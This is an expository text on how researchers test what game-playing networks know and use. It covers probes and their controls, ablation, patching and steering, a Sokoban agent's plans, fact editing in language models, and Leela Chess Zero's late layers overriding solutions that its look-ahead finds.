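Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a chess network's knowledge using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is not a reinforcement learning agent. They trained probes on standard positions to recognise concepts such as a knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot easily drive the knight away. Accuracy for outposts fell from 83.6% on standard positions to 72.4% on Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies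 on memorised patterns.

The drop has other possible causes. Probes trained and tested on Chess960 reached only 72.5% for outposts. If the original probe had merely learned a pattern specific to standard chess, retraining should have helped. But the retrained probes had little data to learn from, since the whole Chess960 set contains 240 positions. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions may be harder for the network, but their data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

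When researchers know the likely correlate, they can hold it fixed. *ALER* tested whether an agent walking through a series of corridors, each with its own cue, still held the previous corridor's cue in memory. It trained separate probes for each value of the current cue, so that the probes could not infer the previous cue from the current one. With corridors of length 50, the probes still reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 0.99.

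Shuffling labels can serve the same purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from language models' activations at different positions in their reasoning. A probe could have scored well just by identifying the position and predicting the usual success rate there. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among cases at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

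### What a linear probe can miss

A low probe score is weaker evidence that the network lacks a concept than a high score is that it has one. Suppose a concept is true exactly when one of two activations is on and the other is off. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, because it relies on a weighted sum, but a later layer of the network could still compute the concept easily.

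A network may encode knowledge non-linearly, in which case a small non-linear probe can succeed where a linear one fails. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, in several languages. But a larger probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so it needs the same controls. Nor is a non-linear probe always more accurate. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy from 0.961 to 0.969 in one case and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another.

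This uncertainty affects the AlphaZero results. Stockfish's threat score became harder to predict in later blocks. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. McGrath and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Concepts that no one tested

A probe can detect only what someone has thought to label. Before the adversarial attacks on KataGo, hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe to detect large rings of stones. A long list of successful probes may therefore make an account of a network's knowledge seem more complete than it is.

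This fault shows up as activity that the tested concepts do not explain. In AlphaZero, scores for most concepts stopped rising halfway through the network, though ten more blocks followed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks are choosing moves or computing things that the tested concepts do not cover. When they broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. Testing more human concepts might explain some of them. But *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that looking at a machine through human knowledge limits what people can discover, and it searches AlphaZero's network for new concepts instead.

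## Testing whether the agent uses what it holds

To test whether an agent uses information a probe has found, researchers change the activations that carry it and watch what the agent does. In the warehouse robot, switching on b, the activation for a person in the left aisle, would not change the choice of aisle, because its weight is zero. Changing a, the number of metres by which the left aisle is shorter, could reverse the choice. Real networks spread information over many activations, so researchers have to decide which ones to change, what values to give them and what to compare the result with.

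### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on a part of its network:

1. Measure how well the agent performs on a set of situations.
2. Choose a part of the network, such as a neuron or a layer, and replace its activations with a fixed value.
3. Run the agent on the same situations and measure how much its performance drops.
4. Do the same to randomly chosen parts of the same size. If performance drops just as much, the chosen part is nothing special.

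The fixed value is often zero, but zero is not always neutral. For the robot, setting a to zero would mean the two aisles were equally long. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the part's average activation slightly more principled. Either way, ablation removes everything the part carried, so a drop in performance shows that the agent needed something there but doesn't show what it needed.

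Activation patching can isolate a single fact:

1. Choose two situations that differ only in that fact, such as an aisle with a person in it and the same aisle empty.
2. Run the agent on both, and record its activations and the probability it gives to each action.
3. Run it on one of the situations again, but overwrite some of the activations with those from the other.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from one recorded result towards the other.
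5. Repeat for other parts of the network.

Suppose the robot brakes with probability 0.9 when a person is in the aisle and 0.1 when the aisle is empty. If patching one layer from the run with the person into the run with the empty aisle raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the patch has restored (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or half, of the difference.

Patching activations from the "person" run into the "empty" run tests whether they are sufficient to make the robot brake, while patching the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results. Suppose the robot brakes when either its camera or its floor sensor detects someone. Patching an "empty" camera signal into the "person" run will change nothing, because the floor sensor still works, so the camera will wrongly seem irrelevant. Patching a "person" camera signal into the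 "empty" run will make the robot brake and reveal the camera's role. If the robot brakes only when both sensors detect someone, only the test of necessity will reveal the camera's role.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how success is measured or how the input is altered could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of the model mattered. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore suggests that auditors check whether the altered input is the kind of input the network normally receives, and repeat the analysis with other measures, alterations and random seeds.

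Steering tests whether pushing an agent's activations towards a concept changes its behaviour in a way that fits the concept. Researchers add a vector that represents the concept, often a probe's weights, to the activations while the agent runs. They repeat this with random vectors of similar length, because any large enough disturbance may change what the agent does.

| Method | Question | Baseline |
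|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Does the behaviour depend on this part? | Ablating random parts of the same size |
| Patching | Does this part carry the fact that makes the difference? | The unpatched results for both situations |
| Steering | Does pushing towards this concept produce fitting behaviour? | Random vectors of similar length |

### The plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues combined probes with steering to find out whether an agent that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In their version of the puzzle, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier research on a chess network had found look-ahead but had not investigated planning more broadly.

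The agent is model-free, so it has no separate component for simulating moves. Its network, a design called DRC that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Agents of this kind solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which gives them more ticks. That could be a sign of planning, but rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

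Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts, each of which applies to a single square:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will do so next.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended. A successful probe therefore predicts the agent's future behaviour from its present activations.

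The main probes used only the 32 activations for the square in question, so they had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They did far better than probes trained on the raw input. In one comparison, the third-layer probe had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.84 for the four directions, while the raw-input probe scored zero for three of them. The raw-input probe is a weak control, because the contents of a single square give little information about the rest of the puzzle. It improved considerably when the probes were given a 3×3 patch of squares, but the probes trained on the network's activations still predicted much better.

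When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These decoded plans often contained mistakes, more in the agent's own path than in the routes for the boxes. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes forming at once. Some changed when a route turned out to be blocked. In one level, the plan first routed a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut off another box and its target. A few ticks later, the plan had switched to a longer route that left the corridor open.

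The researchers also altered the levels partway through. In the examples they show, the agent formed a new plan when they added a wall across its planned route. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan sometimes stayed the same. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

Extra computation improved the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and the probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks in all three layers. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. If the agent searches backward from that box, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor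 was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

### Steering the agent onto a worse route

All of this is still evidence from observation. The plans might be a by-product of the computation that chooses the moves, like a dashboard display that has no effect on the engine. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans directly, using the rule:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of 32 activations for a square, w_k is the probe's list of weights for class k, and g′ replaces g. The change always raises the probe's score for class k at that square by w_k · w_k, the squared length of w_k. With the three activations from the earlier chess example, (2, 0.5, 1), and the weights (1, −2, 0.5), the score would rise from 1.5 to 6.75. The experiment tests whether the agent then acts as if class k were present there.

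The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and without interference the agent took the short one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. They did the same with routes for a box in another set of levels. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

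| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better in every layer. The difference was clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors hardly ever worked. For the agent's own route, random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because anything that keeps the agent off the short route leaves it only the long one. Their results also varied widely. In the third layer, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked in well over half of the levels. An assessor who tried only one set of random vectors could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

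Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent play better. They built 200 levels with the corridor trap, and the agent could solve none of them without time to think. Adding vectors that marked the corridor entrance as part of the agent's path, or the first box as one to be pushed out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is hard to explain as damage, since damage rarely makes an agent plan further ahead. But the effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the box vectors alone did no better than random ones.

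### From the plans to the weights

Steering shows that the agent uses its plans but not how it makes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the answer in the weights of another network with the same design. The 32 activations per square in each of three layers can also be seen as 96 grids, or channels, each with one activation per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They use the name "path channels" for the 59 channels that hold parts of the plan.

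The network's weights are arranged in kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. The kernels build a plan as follows:

1. Some kernels respond to the boxes, the targets and the agent, and start short path segments next to them.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen the segments. If "push right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right. Other kernels do the same in reverse, working back from a target.
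3. Kernels for turning pass the activation to a channel for another direction. They have smaller weights, so a route tends to go straight on when it can.
4. Walls produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along a route that has hit a wall, which erases its last few squares and lets another route grow.
5. Where two directions compete on a square, each channel suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
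6. Other channels pick out the next move from the finished plan.

The network also has separate channels for moves in the near and the more distant future. It needs them when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked this account in several ways. First, they erased a channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from its current input. This kept the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout would have. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

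They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different next move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for vectors from probes. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe vectors. The researchers conclude that the probes had picked up some channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 20.7% is consistent with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved, because their test counts whole levels in which the agent had a choice of routes. The newer test counts single moves, including many during which the agent is pushing a box and its own movement channels have no effect.

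The researchers also tested parts of the mechanism separately, and the results supported their account. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They also used their account to fix a failure. The network failed a zigzag puzzle on any board larger than 15×15 because the activations faded as the route grew. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve the puzzle on boards up to 25×25. The researchers found similar channels and extension kernels in four other networks, trained separately, and most of these networks showed the same competition between directions.

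The most useful test for an assessor examined the agent's apparent preference for short routes. Judging by the mechanism, a short route usually wins because it is the first to connect a box to its target. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. The agent normally takes short routes and its training included a small penalty for every step, so an assessor might have concluded that it wants to save steps and wrongly predicted the shorter route.

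The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. The channels outside the plan also matter somewhat, as the 10.5% drop shows. These findings come from one network design and one game. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different kind of network and from a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

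### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real situation would produce. Suppose that the values of two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One situation gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first activation from the first situation into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that repeated patching will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods produce such states in practice.

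Some of these shifts are harmless, such as an unusual value of b, which cannot affect the robot's choice. Others can make a false explanation look true. Suppose the difference between the aisles is never more than 30 metres, and an unused neuron makes the robot turn left whenever a exceeds 50. A researcher who sets a to 100 will see the robot turn left, as expected, but through a pathway that never operates in the warehouse. Grant and colleagues do not claim that earlier findings are wrong. They propose a training method that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones, and describe it as a first step.

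The strength of an intervention is therefore worth varying. In the Sokoban study, weak vectors had little effect, while overly strong ones worked less often, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations outside their usual range. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control because they disturb the network about as much, but they do not prove that the probe vectors left it in a natural state.

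Other parts of a network can also make up for the loss of one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer (which moves information between words) in a language model caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation restored about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, a part that contributed 10 points to the right answer would seem to contribute only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour across several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

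It is tempting to imagine a spare part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually. They then measured how much other parts of the network helped or hindered the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

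E = own + γλ

Here E is a part's contribution to the right verdict, and λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how much its contribution changes per unit of λ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the part contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the intact model, where it works against the right verdict, and 0.5 once the signal is removed. It may look as if the part starts compensating for the lost signal, but own and γ are the same in both cases and only λ has changed.

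Of the 81 parts that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. But Ahmad and colleagues had selected the parts for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Whichever explanation is right, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. The Sokoban network has several channels for each direction, so erasing one might have little effect even if nothing else adjusted.

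An intervention can also have side effects, so researchers need to measure behaviour that should stay the same as well as behaviour that should change. Requiring the Sokoban agent to finish the puzzle was a partial check for side effects.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

The activations studied so far concern the agent's current situation. Facts stored in the weights raise a further problem, because a test that finds where a fact is stored may not show where to change it. Research on language models showed this over several years.

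Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, a form of patching with three runs. In the first, the model reads a sentence about the Space Needle and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a few activations from the first run, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

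Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of one middle layer at the last word of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, rather than the attention layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers store facts.

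To test this, they edited one of those layers with a method called ROME. It treats the layer's weights, W, as a lookup table in which a subject's name produces a key, k, and the table returns a value, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first finds a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The vector u is the key adjusted for how other keys are distributed, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the table returns the new value. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The edit worked at the location found by tracing, which seemed to confirm the tracing result.

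Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the two results were connected. If tracing shows where a fact is, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They compared tracing and editing for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

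One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more in these tests, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what another has stored. Meng and colleagues had guessed that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. If so, tracing may correctly show where information flows but still be a poor guide to where to intervene. The experiments used short factual sentences and fairly small models, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge.

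*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites this warning as a reason for trying edits across many layers of Mamba, a language model with a different design. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit is any evidence of location. They used an existing method for making a model more truthful. It uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers), then steers those heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there.

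Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing 16 random heads this way often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both worked about as well as retraining across the whole model. When they edited single heads, five of the 24 they picked at random worked as well as the full retraining, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

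This does not undo the Sokoban results, because the claims differ. Bush and colleagues took vectors from probes trained only to predict the agent's behaviour, added them to the matching squares, and compared them with random vectors in the same places. They did not search for whatever change would produce the long route. Their comparison shows that the direction of the vector matters. It would not show that the plan exists in only one layer, and the probes found it in all three.

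## When the network finds the right answer and the agent does something else

The Sokoban agent's actions mostly followed the plan in its network. But a network can use a sound method to reach the right answer and still output a different action. The clearest example comes from the open chess project Leela Chess Zero.

### How Leela chooses a move

Like KataGo, Leela normally combines a neural network with a search. The network researchers have studied most closely is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. It represents each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model represents each word, with 768 activations per square in every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. After the last layer, a policy head gives every legal move a probability. It scores each move using only the activations of the squares the piece leaves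 and lands on. A separate value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

In each position it reaches, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found so far after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The factor c changes slowly and sets how much P matters. The search therefore tries likely moves first and tries moves that turn out well more often. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

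To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search and play the policy head's most probable move. Each move then takes one pass through the 15 layers. A bot that played this way earned a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings but lower than those of the best humans.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether that single pass includes look-ahead or only rules of thumb about the current position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded those a much smaller network could solve and kept those Leela solved, leaving about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's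 turn counts as one move, h4 is the landing square of the third move.

They first used patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)). Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

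One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the policy head can use it. Zeroing that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, so that the network could not compute what the rook would do there. In puzzles longer than three moves, this kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

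Finally, a simple probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in a particular kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. The researchers also kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their data could not show what happens when the look-ahead points to one move and the network plays another.

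### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The signal weakens with distance. A probe for the seventh move's landing square had low accuracy, though still higher than on a random network.

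The mechanism also varies with the position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head is more active when it doesn't.

To test whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines by where they lead. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For an assessor, the more pressing problem is that the network may not play the move its look-ahead supports.

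### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this with the logit lens, a method that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. They expanded the work in 2026 under the title *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The method relies on the fact that each layer adds its result to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. The policy head can therefore read the running total at any depth:

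1. Run the network as usual up to a chosen layer.
2. Set the contributions of all later layers to zero, but keep the steps that rescale the activations.
3. Apply the policy head and record the probability of each move.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its readings of earlier layers could be meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play chess against each other. Ratings rose from 351 for the input to about 1,000 for the middle layers, 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. The readings are evidently meaningful, although those from the middle layers produce weak chess. A refinement called the tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

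They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right first move ranked first at some layer but not in the output. They included a puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%, so the network could find the rest of the solution when given the first move. With otherwise similar filters, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

With 15 layers to read, the right move could sometimes rank first in one of them by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed signs of look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could apply it. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

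They also tested whether the forgotten answer depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection in layer 12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other connections were cut. Also cutting a similar connection in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Because information can take other routes, 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often the answer depended on look-ahead. The results show that many of the forgotten answers came from look-ahead, but not that all did.

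### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Stockfish puts Black at least four pawns behind after any other move. The table shows the probability of the right move and of some alternatives, with the layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (right) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
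| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The right move leads from layer 0, but four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so the first layer may simply give captures a high probability. Layer 12, where the look-ahead head operates, provides stronger evidence that the network finds the right move. Its probability jumps to 88% there, while those of the other captures fall sharply. Two layers later, the network gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8, which loses. The look-ahead still has some influence on the output, since cutting its one connection in layer 12 lowers the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

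For the puzzle position, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning. When the network evaluates the position after the right move, the estimate rises to 99.8%. The value head favoured the position after the right move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, and its average estimate rose from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it.

These estimates are consistent because the value head learned to predict how games would end given the moves the engine tends to play. The value of a position should therefore equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the probability of each move. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move had an average probability of 16.9% and led to an estimated 75.7% chance of winning. It contributed 0.169 × 0.757, or 12.8 percentage points, to a weighted average of 23.0%, which is close to the direct estimate. An assessor who checked only the value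 of the current position would get no warning, because that value is consistent with the network's poor choice.

### What overrides the solution

The right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured this with Stockfish's hand-written scores, which earlier research had used to label concepts in AlphaZero. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score when moves are chosen with that layer's probabilities. If a layer gives probability 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 10, the average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the early and middle layers tended to favour attacking, while the late layers increasingly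 favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tested the explanation by steering the network. They calculated which change to the activations would most affect its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, averaged that change over positions from ordinary games, and pushed layer 13 in the opposite direction. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random vectors did much worse. The researchers had chosen the setting without using any of the forgotten puzzles, and with it the network solved 71.7% of them.

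Part of this gain may not come from recovering lost answers. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so anything that makes a network more aggressive should help it solve them. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The researchers checked whether their vectors merely promoted captures, checks and sacrifices. Three of the four safety-related scores worked better than their links to such moves would predict, though those links explained some of the effect.

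Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the middle layers' readings hardly changed, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds came in the final layer, which is what we would expect if steering weakens a late override. A learned preference for safety is therefore a well-supported explanation, but the researchers have not worked out how the weights implement it. They also ran the steering and ablation tests on only one network, although several other Leela networks forget solutions too.

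The override probably arose because positions like the forgotten puzzles never came up in training, and caution that pays off in ordinary games carried over to positions where it loses. Faulty training targets do not explain it. The policy head learns to match the search's choices, and when the researchers ran the training version of the search on every forgotten puzzle, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. The network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training.

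### What this means for an assessor

Finding a sound method inside an agent does not show that the method decides its actions. This problem is harder to detect than the one in the warehouse robot, whose network carried information about people but gave it a weight of zero. Ablation confirms that Leela's look-ahead affects the output, but other influences can outweigh it. Similarly, engineers might find a mechanism in the robot that plans routes around people, and show that disabling it makes the robot less careful. The robot could still drive into someone in an unusual layout if a later layer weighted the shorter aisle heavily enough.

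An assessor therefore needs to know how often the answer the method finds in the network matches the agent's action, especially in situations that were rare in training. The sample must include failures, because a study of only the puzzles that Leela solves would suggest that the network acts on its look-ahead whenever it has one.

Conversely, a wrong action doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability to get it right. Adding one vector was enough to make Leela solve most of the forgotten puzzles. A test of behaviour alone could miss a dangerous ability that a small change to the agent or its situation might bring out.

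The last layers raise the network's rating by about 600 points over the second-to-last layer, so they are not a defect. Removing them would let the network solve some puzzles it now gets wrong, but it would play much worse overall.

### Adding the search back

All of these failures occur when the policy network plays without search. In the full engine, search corrects most of them. The table shows how often the engine plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles when it takes move probabilities from either the output or the second-to-last layer. The value head is the same in both cases.

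| Search budget (positions) | Probabilities from the output | Probabilities from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search formula explains the recovery. Suppose the engine has made 16 visits in the worked puzzle, ten of them to the queen's retreat to c8 and none to the right move. With c = 1.7 and a Q of −0.99 for both moves (only a provisional value for the untried one), the retreat scores −0.99 + 1.7 × 0.37 × 4/11, or about −0.76. The right move scores −0.99 + 1.7 × 0.058 × 4/1, or about −0.60, so the engine tries it next. The value head then evaluates the position as an almost certain win, the move's Q rises to nearly 1, and the search keeps returning to it.

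This works only because the value head evaluates the resulting position correctly. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the training version of the search missed the right move, mostly because the value head rated the position after that move as lost. Search can make up for a poor choice of moves to examine, but KataGo's defeats showed that it helps much less when the network wrongly evaluates the positions the search reaches.

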